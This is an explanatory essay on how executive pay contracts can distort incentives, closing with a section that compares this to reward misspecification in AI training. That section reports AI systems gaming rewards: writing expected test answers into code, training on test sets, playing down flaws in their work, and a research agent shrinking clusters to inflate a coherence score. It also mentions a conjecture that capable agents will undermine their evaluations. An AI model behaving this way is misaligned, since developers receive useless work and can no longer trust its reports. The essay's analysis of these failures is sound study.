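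*Short-Termism and Capital Flows* (Jesse Fried and Charles Wang, 2018) found that net payouts to shareholders by all listed companies were only about 41% of profits between 2007 and 2016, and that investment rose. Net payouts are dividends and buybacks minus the money shareholders put back by buying new shares. These findings weigh against another common complaint, that companies hand so much cash to shareholders that they have none left to invest. Companies in the S&P 500 did pay out about 96% of their profits over the same period, before subtracting purchases of new shares. But profit is what remains after a company has paid for its research, so a company that pays out all its profit can still do a lot of research.

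Fried and Wang's figures weaken the claim that listed companies as a group are short of cash. But an executive whose company has plenty of cash can still cut research to meet a forecast, because research spending reduces reported profit.

### Companies whose CEOs own a lot of them

Ulf von Lilienfeld-Toal and Stefan Ruenzi found in *CEO Ownership, Stock Market Performance, and Managerial Discretion* (2014) that an investor who used public information to buy shares in companies with high CEO ownership would have earned 4% to 10% a year more than the shares' risk seemed to justify. The advantage was largest where outside shareholders had little control and competition was weak. CEOs with large stakes also did less empire building, as Jensen and Murphy would have hoped. These results suggest that tying a CEO's wealth to the share price does not do serious damage on the whole.

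Ownership itself probably doesn't add 7% a year, since at that rate such companies would double in value relative to others within about ten years. CEOs may keep large stakes because they expect their companies to do well, and founders may simply be unusual people. Returns are also an indirect measure, because a benefit investors already understood would be in the price from the start and produce no extra return.

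The result is still evidence against a general claim that share ownership makes executives destroy value. It is consistent with the vesting studies, which concern shares a CEO is about to sell, not a large stake she keeps for many years.

### From one company to the economy

The firm-level results look very different in size from the economy-wide ones, partly because they answer different questions.

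| What changes | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| More of the CEO's equity vests (Edmans and colleagues) | $1.8 million a year less investment at the median company | Other quarters at the same company |
| Options vest early (Ladika and Sautner) | $14 million less investment at the median company | Companies that had to act in a different year |
| A company just meets its forecast (Terry) | Research growth 4.4 points lower | Companies that just missed |
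| Earnings pressure ends everywhere (Terry) | Growth 0.047 points higher, average company value 1.25% lower | A simulated economy with the pressure |

A cut in spending at one company can overstate the loss to the economy. The company may make up the spending a few months later, as some did in the vesting study, or a competitor may take on the project. Shareholders who receive the unspent money can invest it in another business. But the company's own loss leaves out the benefit its research would have brought to other companies and to customers, and comparisons between companies leave out any caution they all share. Because the sizes of these opposing effects are uncertain, multiplying one company's loss by the number of companies doesn't give the national loss.

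### Reporting twice a year

If earnings targets cause short-termism, setting fewer of them might help. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting American listed companies report results twice a year instead of every quarter (*Semiannual Reporting*, 2026). Companies reported twice a year from 1953 until the SEC introduced the current quarterly system in 1970, according to *More on the SEC's Optional Semiannual Reporting Proposal* (2026).

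The semi-annual reporting proposal was still pending in late November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented a group of professors' view that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. The campaign group Keep It Quarterly (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed. The count shows how unpopular the idea is, but campaign letters are weak evidence of whether companies would invest more.

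Investors mainly fear having less information. Almazora (2026) reported in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* that the CFA Institute, a body for investment professionals, and groups representing financial advisers warned of wider information gaps. *Keep quarterly corporate reporting* cites research finding that traders' knowledge becomes steadily more unequal as the last report gets older. Each report would also cover six months instead of three, so investors might react more strongly to it, which would give executives more to gain from inflating it.

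The evidence on investment is mixed. Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam found that investment fell by a large amount at American companies that had to start reporting more often between 1950 and 1970. Britain stopped requiring quarterly reports in 2014, but Pozen, Nallareddy and Rajgopal found no statistically significant rise in investment there, according to Stout's *SEC's Semiannual Reporting Proposal*.

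The British result is less informative than it looks, because fewer than 10% of companies there stopped publishing quarterly reports. Even if a tenth had stopped and each had raised its investment by 10%, average investment would have risen by only 1%, which a study could easily miss.

The SEC's own case has a similar difficulty. According to CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation, the SEC argues that less frequent reports would reduce short-termism, and that investors would lose little because companies could still publish quarterly earnings voluntarily. But executives at companies that did so would still have a forecast to meet every three months.

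## Contract changes meant to restore the link, and where they fail

A board can change its CEO's contract, though not how often the law requires companies to report. Most proposals would make her wait longer for her shares, let the company take back pay, or give her more goals, while a few would remove goals.

### Longer vesting, and shares held after leaving

In Stein's model, the damage depends on *w*, the fraction of the CEO's shares that she is about to sell, and longer vesting lowers *w*. Suppose she gets the same number of shares every year and sells each batch as it vests. She then sells about a third of her holding each year with three-year vesting, and about a fifth with five-year vesting. With the earlier figures, moving from three-year to five-year vesting cuts the value she destroys from $12.5 million to $3.1 million.

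If everything vests when the CEO leaves, the temptation returns. On the same figures, she would destroy $50 million if she were about to sell half her shares. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried therefore proposed in *Paying for Long-Term Performance* (2010) that executives wait for a fixed period after vesting and then sell gradually, whether or not they still have the job. They advised against making executives hold everything until retirement, because a CEO with a large fortune in shares she couldn't sell would have a reason to retire early. Britain's corporate governance code took a similar approach in 2018, raising the recommended minimum period for vesting and holding from three years to five and adding a provision for companies to set a policy on the shares executives keep after leaving.

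Having to wait to sell shares makes them worth less to an executive, who would rather spend some of the money or spread it across other investments. If each extra year cuts an award's value to her by 8%, a board that lengthens the wait from three years to five has to grant $11.8 million of shares to give her the same value as $10 million did before.

Luck also builds up over time. In the research-and-selling example, suppose the share price mostly reflects selling after one year and reflects more of the research as the years pass. The table applies the earlier formulas for distortion and risk, assuming that the variance of luck grows in proportion to the wait.

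| When the company pays her | What the price reflects | Share of first-best surplus, ignoring risk | Share after the cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | *r* + 4*s* | 22% | 19% |
| After 5 years | 3*r* + 2*s* | 89% | 44% |
| After 20 years | 4*r* + *s* | 100% | 25% |

These invented numbers show why the best wait can be long but shorter than the maximum. Real executives may mind risk less than the example assumes. According to *Understanding CEO-Employee Compensation Dynamics* (Blanco-Fernández, 2026), Albuquerque and colleagues found in 2024 that the extra pay executives get for bearing risk is often small.

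The evidence for longer vesting is mostly indirect. *The Risk of Rewards* (2021), by FCLTGlobal, a non-profit that promotes long-term investing, puts the average duration of American CEO pay at about 1.7 years for 2006 to 2009, counting salary and bonus as having no wait. Companies with shorter durations had higher abnormal accruals, but their boards may have differed in other ways. FCLTGlobal admits that claims about the long-term effects of longer vesting on behaviour and company performance rest more on theory than on evidence. The studies of vesting dates and early-vesting options are better evidence that timing matters, though they don't show that five years works better than three. They also suggest that a single large vesting date after five years would mostly postpone the problem, so boards should spread the dates out.

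### An account that rebalances itself

A fall in the share price also weakens the CEO's incentives, and longer vesting doesn't fix this. If her shares lose most of their value, a further 10% change in the price hardly matters to her. Boards can give her more shares, but then she gains from the fall, as Ferrari and colleagues found with awards of a fixed dollar value.

Alex Edmans, Xavier Gabaix, Tomasz Sadzik and Yuliy Sannikov proposed a different solution in *Dynamic CEO Compensation* (2012). The board puts the CEO's pay into a locked account of company shares and cash, and keeps shares at a set proportion of its value, say 60%. Suppose the account holds $6 million of shares and $4 million of cash, and the share price halves. The account is now worth $7 million, of which only 43% is in shares. To get back to 60% and restore the CEO's incentives, the board uses $1.2 million of her cash to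 buy more shares.

The account releases money to the executive gradually, and continues to do so after she retires. In this model, her pay should also become more sensitive to performance as she nears retirement, because she has fewer years of future pay left to reward what she does today.

The account still measures the executive's performance by the share price. If investors can't see a cut in research until five years after she leaves, and the account has emptied by then, she won't lose any of that pay for making the cut.

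### Long-term CEOs with short-term managers

A CEO carries out her plans through managers whose own pay may depend on this quarter's results. Blanco-Fernández simulated such a company, with 12 yes-or-no decisions divided among three departments. The value of each decision depends on several of the others. The department heads earn bonuses based on their own department's current performance and propose policies that would raise those bonuses. The CEO combines the proposals and adopts a new combination only if she expects it to increase her own pay over her planning horizon of 1, 10 or 100 periods.

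The CEO who looked only one period ahead did best. When all decisions could affect one another and each depended on five others, her company ended at 91% of the best possible performance, compared with 82% for a CEO who looked 10 periods ahead and 81% for one who looked 100 periods ahead. Average performance over the whole run was 87%, 77% and 70%, respectively. The far-sighted CEOs passed up immediate improvements for later ones that depended on proposals their department heads never made.

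The simulation suggests that a CEO's long horizon may achieve little if the people who supply the options she chooses from have short ones. Wells Fargo's branch bankers, for example, would have served a long-term CEO poorly because they had daily sales targets. The simulation doesn't show that long vesting harms companies. Blanco-Fernández varied how far ahead the CEO plans but kept her pay formula the same, with no vesting schedule. A given policy also performs equally well whenever the company uses it, so the model has nothing like research, which costs money now and pays off later, for a short-sighted CEO to sacrifice.

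### Clawbacks

A clawback removes some of the ways executives can profit from false accounts. Under SEC rules (2022), a listed American company that has to correct a material error in its accounts must recover the excess incentive pay that current and former executives received over the previous three fiscal years. Suppose a CEO earned a $1 million bonus on reported profit of $100 million under the earlier bonus schedule, but the actual profit was $95 million. She should have received $750,000, so she owes the company $250,000. She owes it even if she did nothing wrong, and smaller corrections can also trigger the rule, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2025).

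The rule covers pay that depends on financial results or the share price, but not restricted shares that vest with time alone. An executive whose false accounts raised the price of those shares can therefore keep the gain unless the company's own policy goes further. Intelligize's *Companies Going Above and Beyond Clawback Requirements* reports that about two thirds of companies in a survey by the pay consultants FW Cook extend their policies to other kinds of pay.

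Companies have recovered little pay so far. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) describes a count of 118 companies that had checked whether they needed to recover pay. Only 19 did, and they recovered $9.8 million in total, a little over half the median S&P 500 CEO's yearly pay. The median recovery was $193,000. The sums may be small because the rule deters misreporting or because it rarely reaches the pay that matters, and we can't tell which from this count.

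Some early evidence points to deterrence. Accounting researchers used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that the new rule forced to adopt a clawback policy with companies that already had one. The newly affected companies hired more accountants and paid higher audit fees, according to the Leeds School of Business' *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025). The researchers had expected boards to protect executives by raising their pay or making it depend less on performance, but found no sign of either. Restatements often take years to appear, so it is too early to know whether the accounts have become more accurate.

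More accurate accounts won't help much if executives reach their targets in other ways. In *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015) matched 236 companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks in the 2000s with similar companies that hadn't. After adoption, companies manipulated accruals less but cut more spending in areas such as research and overheads, and total earnings management didn't fall. Clawbacks don't apply when a CEO cuts research to meet a target, because the cut doesn't make the accounts wrong.

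The switch occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and those whose institutional investors traded often, where missing a target hurts a CEO more. Adopters that made more of these cuts had higher profitability and share returns at first, but the advantage disappeared after three years. This suggests the cuts didn't improve the business, though it doesn't show that they harmed it. Other researchers have interpreted the lower research spending as a curb on overinvestment. The clawbacks also may not have caused the cuts, since adoption was voluntary and a board worried about its accounts might have adopted a clawback and tightened budgets at the same time.

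A clawback also gives an executive a new reason to resist admitting errors in the accounts, since a restatement could cost her pay. A fall in restatements after a firm adopts a clawback is therefore weak evidence that its accounts have improved.

### Debt-like pay

Clawbacks do not deter honest gambles. A CEO paid in shares or options can gain from risks that reduce the company's total value, because shareholders keep the gains while lenders bear part of the losses. Suppose a company owes lenders $60 million, and the CEO can choose between a safe plan and a gamble with equal chances of success and failure.

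| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | $100m | $160m | $20m | $90m |
| Shareholders | $40m | $100m | 0 | $50m |
| Lenders | $60m | $60m | $20m | $40m |

A CEO who owns 1% of the shares gains $100,000 on average by choosing a gamble over a safe plan, though the company loses $10 million. If she also holds 1% of the debt, the gamble costs her $100,000 overall, so she chooses the safe plan. A pension or deferred salary works similarly to debt if she would have to claim it alongside the other creditors in a bankruptcy.

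In *Inside Debt* (2011), Alex Edmans and Qi Liu argued that paying CEOs partly in debt works better than a bonus for staying solvent. A CEO who is about to lose that bonus anyway has no reason to care whether the failed company is worth $20 million or $50 million, but one who is also a creditor recovers more if it is worth more. Edmans and Liu generally recommended that the CEO hold a larger percentage of the company's shares than of its debt, because her effort usually matters more when the company survives.

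Debt-like pay can benefit shareholders too, because lenders charge less interest when they don't expect executives to gamble. It is much less useful at a company with little debt. It could also lead executives to neglect research even more, since research is risky and creditors get none of the extra value if it succeeds.

### When a second measure helps

Another remedy is to pay for something that profit leaves out. In the research-and-selling example, long-run value is 4*r* + *s* and profit is *r* + 4*s*. The best contract that pays only on profit yields a surplus of 1.88. The table shows what happens if the board keeps that contract and also pays 0.25 per unit of a second measure.

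| What the second measure counts | Research | Selling | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second measure | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Research only | 0.72 | 1.88 | 2.73 |
| Research and selling equally | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.48 |
| Selling only | 0.47 | 2.13 | 1.63 |
| A third task that adds no value | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.85 |

The second measure can be imperfect as long as it rewards research, relative to selling, more than profit does. A measure that rewards more selling does harm, even though selling creates value, because the CEO already does too much of it. A goal that rewards useless work, such as collecting sustainability certificates that nobody reads, wastes a little effort. It would also take some of her time away from research if the tasks compete for it.

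### The argument over ESG goals

The largest recent experiment with extra measures used environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals, such as lower carbon emissions, fewer workplace injuries or a more diverse workforce. Supporters hope these goals will make executives consider employees, customers and the environment. Some may also benefit owners, since a company with fewer accidents may keep its staff longer.

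Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation*, examined 97 of the largest American companies and found ESG goals in the 2020 pay packages of just over half. Most of these companies didn't disclose the goals' weight. Among those that did, the weight was usually between 1.5% and 3% of the CEO's pay and never exceeded 12.5%.

The goals were also narrow. Many companies rewarded diversity or workplace safety, but none rewarded its CEO for raising wages or making jobs more secure. Bebchuk and Tallarita argue that adding more goals wouldn't solve this, because fair treatment and good relations with a supervisor are hard to measure, and executives would still favour the goals that are easiest to count.

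Some goals are also easy to meet without helping anyone. Suppose a company has 800 employees earning $80,000 and 200 earning $30,000. If it outsources the 200 low-paid jobs, average pay rises from $70,000 to $80,000, though nobody gets a raise. In another of Bebchuk and Tallarita's examples, a company meets its emissions goal by selling its dirtiest assets to a private buyer, who then supplies it with the same products.

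Bebchuk and Tallarita's most serious objection to ESG goals in CEO pay is that outsiders can hardly ever check them. Most companies either didn't publish clear targets and results or left the score to the board's judgment. Since CEOs have a lot of influence over their boards, Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that these goals mainly give CEOs pay that doesn't depend on performance.

In *How ESG Pay Metrics Change CEO Incentives*, Agarwal, Gómez and colleagues (2025) defend adding ESG goals to CEO pay, using data on 735 American companies from 2008 to 2023. When a company added ESG goals, the incentive from its traditional financial goals weakened by about 20%, and it recovered when the company dropped them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, because a board that wants a CEO to spend time on a badly measured task should reward the well-measured ones less. The reduction almost disappeared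 when the ESG goals were precise.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that boards are behaving rationally. But a CEO who wanted pay that was easier to earn would also welcome vague goals and weaker financial incentives, so Bebchuk and Tallarita's explanation fits much of the same evidence. A one-standard-deviation fall in financial incentives was associated with a rise of only about one point in an ESG score that averaged 60, and with no change in near-term profits or share returns. Rating agencies disagree a lot about such scores, and a company can raise its score by disclosing more.

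### The retreat since 2025

More than three quarters of S&P 500 companies used some ESG measure in executive pay in 2024, up from two thirds in 2021, according to Tonello, Hodgson and Jones, in *ESG Performance Metrics in Executive Compensation Strategies*. Many companies then quickly dropped diversity goals under pressure from conservative activists and the Trump administration. The share of S&P 500 companies using them fell from 52% in 2024 to 22% in 2025, according to Kerber (2025), in *Under pressure, U.S. companies back off DEI pay metrics*. WTW's *Incentives on responsible business practices and sustainability remain as ESG reframing continue* (2026) puts the share higher, at about a third, perhaps because it covers 2024 pay disclosed in 2025. In Europe, by WTW's count, the share fell only from 59% to 56%, though another 18% of companies planned to drop such goals.

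Many companies renamed their diversity or ESG goals instead of dropping them. Among companies that filed pay reports in late 2025 and early 2026, 36% relabelled such a goal and 14% removed one, according to Corporate Board Member's *Security, DEI And Tariffs*. Only 6% still had a goal related to diversity. In 2026, the largest companies removed sustainability measures more often than any other kind of goal, with a net reduction of 10 among the 80 companies that had reported (proxypro (2026), in *ESG Pay Metrics are Out, But What's In?*).

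A board that believed diversity goals raised long-run value should have been reluctant to drop them just because the government had changed. The speed of the retreat suggests that many boards had adopted the goals to satisfy outsiders. But the government had also made the goals legally riskier, which is a sound business reason to drop them, and some boards may have renamed their goals without changing them.

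### Letting the board decide afterwards

A board can also wait until the end of the year to decide part of a CEO's pay. Directors may be able to see that she met her profit target by cancelling a good project, though no contract could have listed every such trick in advance. She also can't aim for a result just above a threshold if she doesn't know where it is.

This works only if directors are willing to reduce pay. Edmans, Gosling and Jenter surveyed directors about CEO pay, and Blanco-Fernández summarises them as saying that good recent performance justifies a raise but poor performance doesn't justify a cut. For example, a formula might pay a bonus of $1.2 million in a lucky year and $800,000 in an unlucky one. If the board raises only the lower bonus, to $1 million, the average bonus rises from $1 million to $1.1 million and the gap between the two halves.

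Hodgson and Jones found in company filings from 2023 to 2025 that boards have been using more discretion in annual bonuses. A proposal from the SEC (2026) would replace the 15 example topics for a company's explanation of its pay with three required ones, and would usually cut the number of executives whose pay companies must report from at least five to two. The SEC expects shorter and clearer reports, but investors could find it harder to learn why a board changed a bonus and to judge whether it should have.

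### Fewer conditions, longer holding

Edmans has argued against ESG goals in pay and recommends long-term shares instead. In the simplest version, the board drops performance conditions and gives the CEO restricted shares that she must keep for many years, so nobody has to choose a target, a peer group or a payout scale.

Granting only restricted shares removes the jumps in pay that make some results worth manipulating. In the earlier example of a $10.5 million grant, a share price 5% higher on the last day raised that day's payout by 37%, because it also raised the number of shares. If the whole grant had been 210,000 restricted shares, the payout would have risen by 5%. The CEO would also have no reason to buy back shares or cut research to move earnings per share over a threshold. She might still do either to please investors, but she would gain little if she couldn't sell her shares soon.

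Unlike relative TSR, simple shares don't try to filter out luck, and they keep most of their value after mediocre results. A board can offset the second problem by granting fewer shares, since executives should value 100 shares they will almost certainly get more than 100 that depend on a target. Simple shares also don't solve the problem of a hidden slowdown, because the CEO still loses money by disclosing it unless the board offers something like a bonus for reporting bad news.

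Few companies have tried holding periods long enough to test the idea properly. The case for it therefore rests more on evidence that thresholds and vesting dates cause problems than on evidence that companies without them do better.

### Hiring someone who prefers the neglected goal

A board that can't measure a goal well can look for a CEO who already cares about it. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau and Sahuguet, 2026) shows when the board should choose someone who cares about that goal more than it does.

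In their model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two goals. She knows more than the board about what each use of the money will achieve, and the company pays her on an imperfect measure of each goal. She dislikes moving away from the split she would personally choose, and the company bears a cost when she moves away from its own preferred split. If results and measures vary equally for both goals, the best manager's preferred budget share for the first goal is lower than the company's by

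(ρ₁ − ρ₂)/(3*c* + *d*)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between what the money really achieves and what each measure records, *c* is how strongly she dislikes leaving her preferred split, and *d* is how costly it is for the company to leave its own.

Suppose the first goal is profit, with a correlation of 0.9, and the second is environmental performance, with a correlation of 0.1. Suppose also that *c* and *d* are both 1. If the company wants to spend 60% of the budget on profit, it should hire a manager who would rather spend 40%. The table compares this manager with one who shares the company's preference.

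| | Manager who prefers 60% | Manager who prefers 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive on profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Incentive on environmental performance | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share of budget spent on profit | 73% | 60% |

The manager who agrees with the company spends too much on profit because her pay mostly rewards profit. The other manager's preference for environmental projects offsets this bias on average, so the company can reward profit more strongly and make better use of her knowledge. In this example, the gain from using incentives is about 9% higher with the manager who prefers environmental projects.

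The company does better with a manager who shares its preferences if she knows nothing that the board doesn't, if both measures are perfect, or if both are worthless. The same is true if the board can tell from one measure exactly how she divided the budget, because it can then correct the split through her pay.

In the model, a CEO who already cares about the environment needs little extra reward, so a company that talks a lot about ESG but ties little pay to it may still be sincere. Bebchuk and Tallarita would see such small incentives as a sign that the goals aren't serious. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure what executives cared about before they got the job and check whether those who cared most had the weakest ESG incentives.

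The same reasoning applies to research. In Terry's model, executives like research more than the owners do, and boards use profit targets to restrain them. Chaigneau and Sahuguet's model suggests that a board with strong profit incentives might deliberately look for an executive with this preference. But it assumes that the board knows what each candidate prefers, and candidates can easily claim to love research. The model also predicts that managers with the right bias will often earn more, which gives candidates another reason to make that claim.

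## Reward misspecification in machine learning

Developers shape an AI system's behaviour through training, whereas a board must choose among candidates who already have preferences. Training often involves scoring what the system does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want, so they face the same problem that boards have with performance measures.

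### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system being trained. It gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next. A reward function assigns each result a number, called the reward. The policy tries many actions, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make actions with higher rewards more likely.

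Some rewards are easy to program, such as one point for code that passes a set of tests. But nobody can write a formula for how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a separate model, called the reward model, to predict their choices. They then use the reward model's scores as rewards for answers that no person reads.

| Pay contract | Training by reward |
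|---|---|
| Shareholders and their board | Developers |
| Executive | Policy |
| Long-run firm value | What the developers want |
| Profit or another accounting measure | A programmed reward, such as passing tests |
| Share price, which is investors' estimate of value | The reward model's score, which is an estimate of human judgement |
| Incentive strength *b* | Roughly, how far training pushes the policy toward high reward |

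*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) also compares designing contracts with designing AI systems. Both kinds of designer have to turn a goal into something they can put into practice, and both leave out part of it when they do.

Reward misspecification means that the training reward differs from what the designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that gets a high reward without achieving the intended goal. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes it as routine in current systems, which write the expected test answers into their code, train on the test set, or play down problems with their work.

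*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports a problem that also arises in executive pay. An AI research agent was improving a system that sorted items into a hierarchy of clusters, and its main measure was how coherent the clusters were. The agent found that it could raise coherence by making more and smaller clusters, until those at the deep levels held one item each and the hierarchy was useless. The engineers limited the number of levels and added a measure of how usable the clusters were. Across 15 runs and more than 150 attempts, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once. The engineers concluded that the criteria conflicted, so the failure was at least partly due to the criteria themselves.

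### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the ways a proxy can fail under pressure into four kinds, and pay offers an example of each.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for noise. Suppose a board hires the candidate with the best past returns. If skill and luck are normally distributed and vary equally, a candidate who beat the average by 20 points a year probably got about 10 of them from skill. She is still the best choice, and the board only needs to halve the lead it expects from her. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to deal with, since ordinary statistics can correct for it.

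In the extremal variant, which is harder to predict, a relationship that holds at ordinary levels of the measure breaks down at extreme ones, where data are scarce. Companies that grow quickly usually have good projects, so growth is a reasonable sign of value. But a company ordered to grow by 30% a year will run out of projects that earn more than investors demand and start on ones that earn less.

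A board can also fall into the causal variant of Goodhart's law by mistaking a correlation for a cause. Companies whose CEOs own large stakes have earned high returns, so a board might give its own CEO a large stake. To the extent that CEOs keep such stakes because they already expect good results, the grant will transfer shares to the CEO without improving the company's results.

In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals acts on the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect when an incentive causes it, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Wells Fargo employees did much the same when they opened accounts nobody wanted.

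The variants overlap. A pay contract always relies on another person's actions, so most of its failures are adversarial in this sense, and the other three variants often describe how the executive causes them. When a CEO meets a growth target through unprofitable expansion, for example, the failure is both extremal and adversarial.

### When leaving something out does harm

Pay contracts and reward functions both leave out things that matter, often with little harm. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when harm is certain. In their model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The agent's reward counts only some of these attributes, and the agent pursues that reward as far as it can.

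Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its owner cares about advertising revenue (*A*), engagement quality (*B*), content diversity (*C*) and community well-being (*D*). True utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*, and users' limited attention means *A*² + *B*² + *C*² + *D*² can't exceed 100. The reward counts only *A* + *B*, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

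| Stage | *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the owner | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the platform started with too little revenue and engagement. Past the point where true utility peaks, each gain in reward lowers it by more than the one before. Raising the reward by 40%, from 10 to 14, lowers true utility by 20%, and the last 1% of reward removes 12% of what remains.

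Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles in a stable state, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. The harm depends on how low that value is. If a missing attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete reward eventually pushes true utility below any given level. This holds exactly when, for every level of utility, the achievable states at least that good form a bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in one attribute can't indefinitely make up for growing losses in another.

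The condition matters because a gain in one attribute can sometimes fully compensate for a loss in another. Suppose true utility is *x* + *y*, this sum can't exceed 10, and the agent is rewarded for *x* alone. The agent can raise *x* without limit by lowering *y*, and utility stays at 10. The harm appears when each extra unit of *x* uses up more and more *y*.

In practice, the harm to a company from neglecting something its pay targets leave out depends on how much worse it can get. Research spending can't go below zero, so neglecting it costs at most what the research was worth, but legal liability for a dangerous product has no such limit.

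The theorem assumes that the agent never stops optimising, and it doesn't establish how soon the harm begins. In the example, the owner gains until the reward reaches 71% of its maximum. To limit the harm, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest discouraging the agent from changing parts of the world that its reward doesn't cover, and letting people revise the reward as they see the results. Boards already revise rewards when they change bonus goals each year.

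### How large the rare errors are

Even a reward that leaves nothing out can contain errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as *M* = *G* + ξ, where *G* is the goal and ξ is an error unrelated to it. They then ask what happens to *G* as someone keeps fewer and fewer options, always those with the highest *M*.

| Goal | Error | What happens to the goal as selection gets stricter |
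|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of all options |

Huge errors are rare under a power law, but far more common than under a normal distribution. If an option scores 50 when the goal can't exceed 1, the error must be at least 49. Under a power law, an error of 50 is nearly as likely as one of 49, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the option is good or bad. A less extreme score would have been better evidence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

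They also give a rule of thumb for errors with such thick tails. Selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. This limit is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995, and no performance measure for executives comes close to that.

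In the power-law case in the table, the worst result is an average option. Harm can be unlimited only if the largest errors occur where the goal is at its worst. Accounting fraud has this pattern, because an honest company can overstate its profit only a little, while a fraudulent one can report almost anything. An investor who bought only the companies with the highest reported profits would end up with a lot of frauds. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a version of the theory without the assumption that the error is independent of the goal.

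El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm with 100,000 different settings. Their measure underestimated how strongly users' tastes would drift toward what they had already seen, but it still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across the settings. However, the setting with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best setting for the goal scored 56,539. They don't offer this as evidence about real platforms. Like the earlier example with profit and the economy, it shows that a high correlation between a measure and a goal doesn't guarantee that maximizing the measure will serve the goal.

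### The multitask pay model applied to AI

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask models of Baker and of Holmstrom and Milgrom directly to AI. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluation covers only some of them. Let *w*ᵢ be how much quality *i* matters to the designers and *r*ᵢ its weight in the reward. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the reward drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' goals, which it has partly absorbed. The distortion index for each measured quality is

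*D*ᵢ = λ*r*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ + (1 − λ)

For an unmeasured quality, *D* is 1 − λ, the lowest value possible. Wang and Huang predict that the agent will put too much effort into a quality if *D* is above 1 and too little if it is below. They use this to explain why language models flatter their users. In their account, people who compare answers tend to favor pleasant ones, so the reward gives pleasantness more weight than the designers would.

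Developers can estimate *r*ᵢ by computing how a reward model's score responds to small changes in an answer. This gives the index one advantage over the pay models, since a board can't directly observe how much weight investors give to research.

But the prediction about too much and too little effort is wrong as stated. Suppose three qualities matter equally, λ is 0.5, and each quality equals twice the square root of the effort spent on it.

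| | Accuracy | Pleasantness | Unmeasured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight in the reward | 1.2 | 5 | 0 |
| Distortion index | 1.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Ideal share of effort | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Actual share of effort | 12% | 86% | 2% |

Accuracy has an index above 1, yet the agent spends much less effort on it than it should, because most of the effort goes to pleasantness. In this example, the index correctly ranks the qualities from most to least favoured, but it doesn't show which ones get too much effort and which get too little.

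The formula's inputs are also hard to get. Developers can estimate λ only after training an agent, by comparing how it behaves with and without evaluation, and the comparison is useless if the agent can't tell the difference. They also need the true weights *w*ᵢ, but if they knew those for the measured qualities, they could put them into the reward.

A deeper problem is that Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as covering one dimension of quality, however sophisticated the evaluator. But in their own model the designers' true objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that maximised it would do what the designers want. The number of scores therefore matters less than whether they respond to each quality in the right proportion, which is what the angle between the two arrows measured in the pay model.

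Wang and Huang claim that giving an agent more tools makes reward hacking steadily worse. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 things to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. Developers who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the 55 but only 10% of the 5,050. The arithmetic is right, but many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter, and one good test of the final result may catch problems from several at once. Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose giving the same model more tools and measuring whether the qualities nobody scores get worse.

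They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will gain more from weakening the evaluation than from doing better work. Wells Fargo's employees weakened the bank's evaluation by sabotaging its satisfaction surveys, which required no unusual capability.

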